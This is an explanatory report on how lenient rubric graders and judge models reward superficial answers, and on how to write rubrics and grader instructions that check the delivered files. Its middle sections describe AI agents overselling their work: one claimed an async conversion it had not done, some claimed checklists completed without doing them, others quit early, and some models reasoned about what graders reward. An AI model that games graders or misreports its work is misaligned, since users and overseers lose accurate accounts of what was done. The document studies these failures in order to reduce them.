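Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size. The judge had credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted material that was merely on the right topic. Training made these mistakes more common, but the mix stayed much the same. This fits the worked example, where the grader's weaknesses don't change and the agent's failures shift to the kinds the grader misses.

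A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the problem, but their evidence is correlational. They also ran each setup only once, and their reference panel consists of judge models too.

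*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up points across criteria. In its experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions with rewards from a weighted sum of criteria. A different judge model then scored it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that played no part in training. The physicians' criteria covered whether the answer got the important decision right, such as clearly telling the user to seek emergency care. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

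The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper also tests other explanations. The trained answers were four times as long as the originals, but a version of the training that shortened them by 42% left the physicians' score almost unchanged, at 27.1. Fine-tuning on good example answers from the same dataset raised the score to 66.3, so the data wasn't the cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, brought the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Adding up points is therefore one cause, but probably not the only one. Even the paper's own method, at 36.8, stayed well below the untrained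 model.

A rising total score can also hide falling scores on parts of the rubric. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total rose.

Rubric training doesn't always have this result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of reward improved writing by 16.0 points on the independent measure, and the researchers don't know why. In *RARE*, training on fixed rubrics raised the quality of video scripts by 8 to 9 points out of 100 on twelve metrics. Replacing criteria that every script already met raised quality by up to another 3.8 points, and human readers' blind preferences supported that further gain. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the training rubrics and scored the final scripts, so its scores are less independent than they appear.

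All of these experiments used written answers, where the text is the deliverable. None of them trained an agent that could leave a file unedited and claim to have edited it. Training that produces padded medical answers could plausibly also produce polished reports on untouched workbooks, but these experiments didn't test that.

Human graders can be affected too. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that people made more errors when evaluating language models' work after the models had trained on human feedback.

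### Noticing it during training

The training score can't reveal this problem, because it also rises when answers only appear to succeed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for the problem directly by tracking the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Both judges grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 training steps.

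Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned what the rubric required. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score gave no such warning because it peaked at or near the end of training.

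Semantic drift may be another warning sign. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* measures it as one minus the correlation between a judge's original and current scores for a fixed set of answers, and gives three causes. The model's answers change, so the judge applies the criterion to new kinds of work; the model learns to satisfy the criterion's wording but not its intention; or, in systems that also train the judge, the judge changes.

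Because the answers are fixed, this measure can detect only changes in the judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judge was GPT-4o-mini throughout, so its drift would have been about zero even as the share of new credits that were wrong rose to 65%. Detecting the other two causes requires grading the model's latest answers with a more reliable judge, as *Rubric Dropout* does. The survey classes semantic drift as a synthesis of the literature, a step below established findings.

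### Overselling by agents in use

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He reported that these agents often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped large tasks early while claiming to have finished.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

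Greenblatt tried to stop the agents from quitting early by making them complete an exit checklist and state that they had done so. Sometimes they stated this without completing the checklist. Reviewer agents helped, but they sometimes overrated the work because of the first agent's write-up. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could be poorly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better while accomplishing less. A developer who keeps the run that reviewers rate highest creates the same feedback loop without any training.

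This is one person's experience, on unusually long and difficult tasks that were hard to check. Greenblatt expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Some regular users say their models rarely lie to them, and some alignment researchers consider today's models quite well aligned but expect the problem to get harder. Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin", though Greenblatt guessed the improvement on tasks like these would be modest. Much of this disagreement may come from people giving agents different work.

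A larger sample of 8,600 real coding sessions gives some idea of how common bad cases are in ordinary use. Researchers had Claude Opus 5 look for overselling in the sessions. They defined overselling as giving a reasonable user too favourable a picture of how good, complete or well tested the work was, when the agent had the evidence for an accurate one. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. In one severe case, a tool for interviewing the user returned 16 empty answers, and the agent wrote up a dozen decisions the user had never made.

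To validate the judge, the researchers tested its instructions on 100 random sessions, compared its verdicts with a small set of hand labels, and reviewed the severe cases themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then gave the strongest argument against each severe verdict and decided whether to uphold it. Most of these checks were for false alarms rather than missed cases, so the true rate could be higher.

The 1.8% also leaves out much of what Greenblatt describes. The researchers chose not to measure laziness, because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent could have done more. The workbook run wouldn't count as overselling, since "Shall I apply this?" makes clear that the edit hasn't happened. The figure also covers all sessions, including successful ones, whereas in Advani's simulated customer-service tasks, about 36% of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success.

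### Whether lenient grading is the cause

These reports establish that agents oversell their work. Greenblatt attributes this to training that rewarded it. On tasks that are hard to check, an agent may have scored better by skipping the parts where it was likely to fail visibly and not mentioning the omission. The parts that Opus skipped fit this explanation, as they were usually harder and difficult to check with a program. OpenAI also reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, explicitly reasoned about what the grader would reward without special prompting. But AI companies publish little about how they grade training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether those graders were lenient.

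Other explanations could account for some of the same behaviour:

- **Limits on length.** Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Training may have penalised long runs or cut them off. This would explain stopping early, but not keeping quiet about the unfinished work.
- **Inability.** An agent may replace a hard problem with an easier one because it doesn't see that the easier one is worthless. Greenblatt often couldn't tell this apart from a lack of effort. It is a weaker explanation when the agent admits the gap as soon as someone asks.
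- **A reaction to hopeless tasks.** *we need to rl less* quotes a suggestion from the essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. It points to research by Anthropic in which something that works like desperation became active inside a model during long tasks that seemed impossible. The essay calls its explanations speculative.

People who agree that training is responsible still disagree about what the models learned. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* argues that Greenblatt's examples look like reflexes, habits that paid off in training and persist where they no longer help. As evidence, it points out that Opus readily accepts that a user dislikes this behaviour and then continues it. A critic in the comments replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The author accepts that this happens too, but considers it a separate phenomenon. Lenient grading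 could produce either one, so settling this dispute wouldn't show whether lenient grading was the cause.

A training experiment could test whether lenient grading causes agents to oversell their work. Researchers would train copies of one agent on the same tasks, some with a grader that opens the finished files and others with a grader that reads only the agent's report. They would train each version with and without a penalty for long runs, then count false claims and early stops on new tasks. If lenient grading is the cause, the copies graded on their reports should oversell more, with or without the length penalty. If all the copies oversell equally, the cause is something else, perhaps habits the model had before this training. Mahmoud and colleagues have already done a version of this experiment for written answers, changing only the judge.

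Simpler tests on existing agents could narrow down the alternatives. If an agent skips a step that it reliably completes when given that step alone, inability isn't the reason. If it stops just as early with most of its context free, it isn't stopping for lack of space, although it may still have learned to stop early from length penalties.

Changes over time may also help show whether grading is to blame. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected similar ones to persist where even experts struggle to check the work. If grading is the cause, overselling should fall fastest on tasks that are easy to check. Those tasks also tend to be easier to do, so a fair comparison would have to match tasks for difficulty.

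## How to write rubrics and grader instructions that hold to the deliverable

The ten-point workbook rubric gives 8 points to an agent that never edits the file. The rubric needs different criteria, because the agent did the things that earn those points and a stricter grader would still have to award them.

### The workbook rubric, before and after

The user asked the agent to "delete the duplicate orders and add totals by region". In the new rubric, the success criteria describe only the saved workbook.

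| Old line | New line | Words in the request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the request (2) | Dropped | None | None |
| Finds the duplicates (3) | The 14 duplicate rows are gone from the saved order sheet, and every other order is still there | "delete the duplicate orders" | Row-by-row comparison with the original |
| Chooses the right formula (2) | The saved workbook has a total for each region, equal to the sum of that region's remaining orders | "add totals by region" | Totals recalculated from the saved rows |
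| Explains the formula clearly (1) | Moved to the process score | None | Log and final message |
| Saves a file that contains the changes (2) | No other data or formula has changed | Implied, since the user asked for only two changes | Cell-by-cell comparison with the original |

The most useful change is in the verbs. "Finds", "chooses" and "explains" describe the agent's work, so a grader can mark those criteria as met after reading the log. To tell whether the rows "are gone", the grader needs the saved sheet, or at least a reliable record of the edit. The second half of that line also matters, because without it an agent could pass by deleting the whole sheet.

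The revised rubric drops "Understands the request" because the grader has no evidence for it apart from the edits. Correct edits show that the agent understood well enough, and understanding that doesn't produce them is no use to the user. The rubric also replaces the old line about saving the file with a check for accidental damage, since both new lines already require a saved file.

The new rubric doesn't mention a formula. An agent might use a pivot table or type in the correct sums, and the user would have totals by region either way. Some users would want the totals to update when an order changes. If the rubric writer thinks any reasonable user would expect this, the requirement belongs in the rubric before grading starts, with a note that the request only implies it.

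A rubric should also allow for choices that the user left open. Suppose the workbook also contains two identical orders placed an hour apart. The rubric should accept either keeping both or removing one as a duplicate, and calculate the totals from whichever rows remain. Otherwise an agent could fail for disagreeing with the rubric writer about something the user never specified.

All three new outcome lines are gates, so a run that misses any of them fails. A developer who wants more detail can also report how many of the two requested changes are in the file. An agent that removes the duplicates but adds no totals has made one of the two changes and still fails.

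Analysis and honesty get scores of their own. The process score can cover whether the agent found all 14 duplicates, picked a workable method and checked its result. The honesty score can cover whether the final message matches the file and mentions anything left undone. The run that stopped at "Shall I apply this?" would then have this record:

- **Outcome:** fail, with neither of the two requested changes made.
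- **Process:** correct diagnosis and a suitable formula, but the agent stopped although it had permission to continue.
- **Honesty:** accurate, since the agent didn't claim to have edited the file.

Everything that a sympathetic grader might admire in the run is there, and none of it raises the success rate.

### Questions, and changes to the rubric

A rubric should specify in advance when an agent may stop to ask a question. A workable rule has three conditions: two readings of the request lead to different results, the available material doesn't settle which reading is right, and a wrong guess would be hard to undo. "Shall I apply this?" fails the first condition. A question about the two orders placed an hour apart might meet all three, but even then the agent could remove the 14 clear duplicates from a copy while it waits.

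If a run ends with a justified question, the grader can label it "waiting for an answer" but should still count it as not delivered. The rubric writer should list the acceptable questions before seeing any runs, because a grader who looks for an ambiguity afterwards can find one in almost any request.

Rubrics will still contain mistakes, and people need a way to fix them without quietly changing what a success is. These rules would cover most cases:

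1. Give every version a number and a date, and keep the old text.
2. For each change, give the words in the request that support it, and say whether anyone had seen the runs before making it.
3. Grade all the stored runs again with the new version.
4. List the verdicts that changed, and have a person check a sample of them.
5. Publish the old and new scores together, and compare agents only on the same version.

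The third rule means that developers have to store the finished files as well as the logs. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, usefully prints its whole rubric and dates it. The rubric is version 1.0, dated 7 August 2026, and testing began on 6 August, so readers can see that the final wording came after the first runs had started. This doesn't mean that anyone fitted the rubric to those runs, but the date lets readers raise the question.

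They also locked the agents' files during grading and compared the files' digital fingerprints before and after, which confirmed that the judges had changed nothing. This matters when judge models have tools that can write to files, because a judge that accidentally saves over a workbook could change every later grader's verdict.

### DUET: instructions revised over rounds of use

A model can write some of the grader's instructions. In DUET, Gao and colleagues had a model revise the instructions of an agent and its grader in turn, without changing the underlying models or tools. On most of the benchmarks, the agent and grader both started with no instructions beyond the task and the tools.

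In each round, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the grader inspects the results and writes a score and a critique. An updating model then reads the critique alongside the actual files and looks for a general habit that would explain any mistakes. It revises the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the agent's in even rounds, so the effect of each change is easier to trace.

The first draft is unrestricted, but each revision is limited to about four separate edits, and later to two. The updating model is also told to avoid rules that fit only one task and to replace old rules instead of adding exceptions. It must judge progress by how results on the same batch of tasks change over time, not by comparing scores from different rounds, because different graders produced those scores. The same problem is a reason to regrade old runs when a rubric changes.

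For SpreadsheetBench, the process produced the rule "Judge the file, not the intent". The rule's explanation describes the workbook run almost exactly. If the intent was clear and the agent had worked out the values but stopped to ask questions without editing the workbook, the run has failed the core task. A workbook with no effective change gets 1 to 3 points out of 10. Questions earn credit only when the request has no single reasonable reading.

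Several other rules support this one:

- **Derive the expected result first.** Before opening the agent's file, the grader works out from the request and the original workbook what a correct result must contain. This makes it harder to read a persuasive answer and then decide that it is what the task required.
- **Compare the output with the input.** A cell-by-cell comparison shows whether the requested changes are there and whether anything else changed. For an untouched workbook, it comes back empty.
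- **Treat the self-report as a claim.** The grader checks what the agent says against the file. If the file is right and the description is slightly wrong, the grader treats that as a minor weakness.
- **Treat an open omission as incomplete work.** This rule comes from the instructions for financial research questions. Honest caveats about data that nobody has published count in the agent's favour, but leaving part of the question unanswered costs marks even if the agent says so plainly.

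For the workbook, a grader following these rules would list the 14 rows and calculate the regional totals before opening the saved file. It would then compare that file with the original and fail the run if they were identical. It would read the agent's final message last, to score it for honesty.

The GDPval instructions make a more questionable allowance. The agent could edit only an Excel workbook, but some tasks also called for a PDF or Word document. The grader has to judge the best substitute the agent could have made in Excel, and a run that lacks only a secondary document can still score 7 or 8 out of 10. This is fair to the agent and helps a developer decide what to improve. But the user still doesn't have the document, so calling such a score "task success" would redefine success again. It would be better to credit the substitute in the process score, or to leave tasks the agent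 can't complete out of the test.

#### What DUET gained

Gao and colleagues tested the graders on pairs of outputs for the same task, where the benchmark's own evaluation favoured one output. The grader scored each output separately. A grader earned full credit if it scored the favoured output higher and half credit for a tie, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over three repetitions with Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader.

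| Benchmark | Pairs | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 34 | 68.4% | 78.5% |
| Financial research questions | 78 | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 95 | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| τ²-bench | 25 | 88.7% | 89.3% |

The gain on GDPval is encouraging because the researchers chose pairs in which the worse workbook looked more complete, with more filled and formatted cells. In the financial pairs, the worse answer had more citations. So the revised graders seem less easily misled by appearances. But the GDPval test has only 34 pairs, so a gain of 10.1 points is between three and four pairs, and the final figure had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across the three repetitions.

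On SpreadsheetBench, where the rule about intent appeared, the gain was less than one pair. Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the benchmark's pairs contain obvious differences between success and failure, which the starting grader already recognised. That can't be the whole explanation, because a grader at 71.9% had plenty of room to improve. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, agreement on SpreadsheetBench rose from 45%, which is worse than guessing, to 55%.

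Agreement on pairs is also a poor measure of leniency. A grader that gives 9 to a finished workbook and 7 to an untouched one gets full credit for the pair, even if 7 is a pass. To find out whether "Judge the file, not the intent" reduces false passes, the researchers would have to run the grader on untouched files with and without that sentence in its instructions. They didn't test any of the rules alone, and no person judged the outputs.

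They did test parts of the procedure on the financial questions. When they revised only the grader, agreement rose only slightly, from 67.9% to 68.8%. This suggests that a grader's instructions improve more when the agent keeps producing new kinds of work to grade. Without a limit on edits, agreement ended at 67.2%, slightly below where it started, so frequent large rewrites may make the grader worse.

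The agent's instructions changed to match. The SpreadsheetBench instructions tell it not to end with "Shall I apply this?" when the target is clear, and describe a run that leaves the workbook unchanged as a failure. The agent's accuracy on the benchmark's own check rose from 72.6% to 84.7%. But two other methods, which revised only the agent's instructions and kept the starting grader, reached 81.6% and 82.8%, so most of the improvement didn't need a better grader.

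Long instructions also led to some GDPval verdicts that the software couldn't read. In one case, the grader called a run excellent, but the software found no score and recorded a middling default. The updating model responded by adding several paragraphs about formatting. It is simpler to reject an unreadable verdict and ask again, as Brueckner and colleagues did in K-Bench, where only 8 of 4,806 assessments needed another attempt.

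### Checking with programs

Grading with a program removes the risk that a grader will sympathise with an agent that almost finished. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Agents' Last Exam*, a collection of 1,490 professional tasks, some of them still under review. The agent can save its work only in a designated output folder, and where possible a program compares the files there with a reference that the agent can't see. Reviewers send a task back for redesign if the contributor's only idea for scoring it is to ask a model whether the result looks right.

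Some results, such as video clips and rendered scenes, still need a judge model. The judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and a program turns the answers into a score. For a chart of regional totals, "Does the chart have a bar for each of the four regions?" is a suitable question, but "Is this a good chart?" leaves the judge to choose its own standard.

This approach limits what a benchmark can ask for. The guidance for contributors rejects the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no checkable target. It recommends having the agent reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters. That is much easier to grade, but a high score wouldn't show that an agent can design a game people enjoy.

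Strict checks also give little information about difficult work. On the 38 hardest tasks in the main results, no combination of model and harness fully passed more than one, and most passed none. Sun and colleagues also publish average scores with partial credit, which ranged from 0 to 12.8 out of 100 on these tasks and could still separate systems with the same pass rate.

A fixed check can also reject a correct result in an unexpected form, as SWE-bench Verified did when its tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. The expert reviewers for *Agents' Last Exam* look for limits that are too narrow or too permissive before admitting a task. For the workbook, a reviewer could try the check on a pivot table, a separate totals sheet and a set of typed-in sums. If the check rejects any of these, it is testing the method instead of the result.

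### Criteria that quote the request

If a model has to write or apply the criteria, it can at least show which words they come from. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) had a model write a checklist for each of 87 tasks from the task's instructions and official tests. Every item had to include an exact quotation from the instructions, and a program rejected any item whose quotation didn't appear in them. The checklists were final before the model that applied them saw any runs.

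That judge marked each item yes, no or abstain, using only tool outputs and file contents in the log. An agent's claim to have done something didn't count. The score was the share of yes verdicts, excluding abstentions.

Requiring each criterion to quote the user's request would remove "explains the formula clearly" from the workbook rubric, because the user never asked for an explanation. It wouldn't reveal missing criteria or stop someone from quoting "delete the duplicate orders" beside a criterion that only requires the agent to identify them. A person still has to check whether meeting each criterion would give the user what the quoted words request.

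The results are promising but not conclusive. Qin and colleagues compared their checklist scores with those of a judge that gave each run a single overall score. The checklist gave a random successful run a higher score than a random failed one 68.9% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 61.9% for the single score. On runs that both methods scored, the estimated gap was 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so the gap could still be due to chance. On 96 runs that people also assessed, the checklist matched 73.0% of their preferences between two runs, and the single score matched 61.3%.

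In another test, they took items that the judge had marked yes and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The verdict changed to no in 73.5% of cases, changed to an abstention in 4.6%, and stayed yes in the remaining 22%. Requiring verdicts to rest on evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge has read the evidence properly.

Abstaining is more honest than guessing, but it can inflate the score if the total leaves out the items the judge abstained on. Suppose a judge sees in the log that the agent found the duplicates and chose a formula, but can't tell whether the workbook changed. If it abstains on the workbook, the run still scores 100%. When a judge abstains on a gate, the run should therefore count as "not verified" until someone opens the file.

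Qin and colleagues reduce this danger by adding the official pass or fail as an extra checklist item after the judge has finished. But a failed run that met all nine of its other items still scored 9 out of 10. The score is useful for its intended purpose of showing how far an agent got, but it isn't a success rate.

Many logs also contain too little evidence for this method. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. In 58 of the 74 pairs it could compare, the solved and unsolved attempts got the same score. The researchers also warn against using these checklists as a training reward, because an agent could learn to produce log entries that match the wording of each item.

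### Graders that open the files

People also have trouble judging runs from logs. In the same study, annotators who saw only the log rated progress at an average of 8.86 out of 10 for successful runs and 7.88 for failed ones. The failed runs may have made real progress, but the log often didn't show the final files that the official tests checked.

A judge with tools can get past this limit by opening the file, querying the database or running the program again. Among the 34 such judges that You and colleagues examined, the most common tools were for running code and searching.

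Tools don't reliably make a judge better. In their survey, You and colleagues compared five judges that actively gather evidence and found uneven gains. But the benchmarks mostly tested whether a judge could predict which of two answers people prefer, so the results don't show much about how well a judge finds missing evidence. They also note that when a system works in stages, a flawed rubric at the start constrains every later judgment. If the rubric only asks whether the agent identified the duplicates, a judge can inspect every file and still pass the unedited workbook.

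K-Bench's judges can open the files and must score what the agent "actually delivered", so they can't count a plan as an analysis or an unrun script as results. Brueckner and colleagues gave nine models the same 178 opening requests from users of K-Dense Web, a platform for scientific work. Three judge models then scored the 1,602 runs, opening an average of four files per assessment.

The judges scored eight qualities separately, including how fully the agent met the request, the quality of its files, its reasoning and its honesty. An agent's scores can differ greatly. Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 6.29 out of 10 for honesty but only 1.38 for its files, and a single average would make it look mediocre at both.

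In 47.9% of the runs, the agent left no file. Those runs averaged an overall score of 5.26 out of 10, compared with 6.68 for runs that left one. Some requests needed only a written answer, so the 5.26 average isn't necessarily a sign of leniency. The judges marked file quality as not applicable in 35.6% of their assessments. Measuring how much credit went to missing work would require looking only at the runs where the user needed a file.

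The rubric leaves room for such credit because it has no gate. A run that addresses the main question but lacks a requested figure or table can get 5 out of 10 for meeting the request. The judge then chooses an overall score based on what mattered most in the task.

Careful wording didn't give the judges a common standard either. They used the same rubric, with written descriptions for scores of 0, 3, 5, 8 and 10, and they ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. Yet the strictest judge rated 22.2% of the runs as good enough to fully satisfy the user, while the most lenient rated 48.9% that way. No person scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which figure is more accurate. All the researchers work for the company behind K-Dense Web, though the company had no part in developing the nine models.

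The three judges together cost about $997, or 62 cents per run. Producing each run cost $2.28 on average, so grading added about 27% to the bill. Grading added modestly to the cost of the three most expensive models, but for four of the nine it cost more than producing the work. The cheapest model cost only about two cents per task, so grading its work cost roughly 30 times as much. A program that compares two workbooks costs almost nothing to run, although somebody has to write and maintain it.

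### A checklist, strongest evidence first

1. **Make the requested result a condition of passing, and give partial credit another name.** The arithmetic alone is enough to justify this. Benchmarks that report both figures also show gaps of tens of points between them.
2. **Grade old runs again whenever the rubric changes.** On τ²-bench's airline tasks, new criteria were enough to change the ranking of agents whose runs had stayed the same.
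3. **Look for requirements that are missing from the rubric, and for ones that nobody requested.** Audits have found many faults of this kind in published benchmarks, though they didn't measure how many a routine review would catch.
4. **Let the grader open the finished files.** On investment-banking tasks, a judge that did so made slightly fewer mistakes than one that read only the log. The benefit depends on the judge model.
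5. **Tie each criterion to a quotation, and let the grader say that it can't tell.** One study found closer agreement with people, on 96 runs. The quotations and the abstentions were part of a larger method, so their separate effects are unknown.
6. **Have the grader derive the expected result first, compare the output with the input and treat the self-report as a claim.** DUET tested these instructions only as a package, with mixed results. A batch of untouched workbooks would quickly show whether they make a particular judge stricter.
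7. **Score analysis and honesty separately, and decide beforehand which questions justify stopping.** K-Bench shows that these qualities can diverge from the quality of the files. The rest of the case is reasoning, because none of these studies compared the same grader with and without separate scores or a rule about questions.
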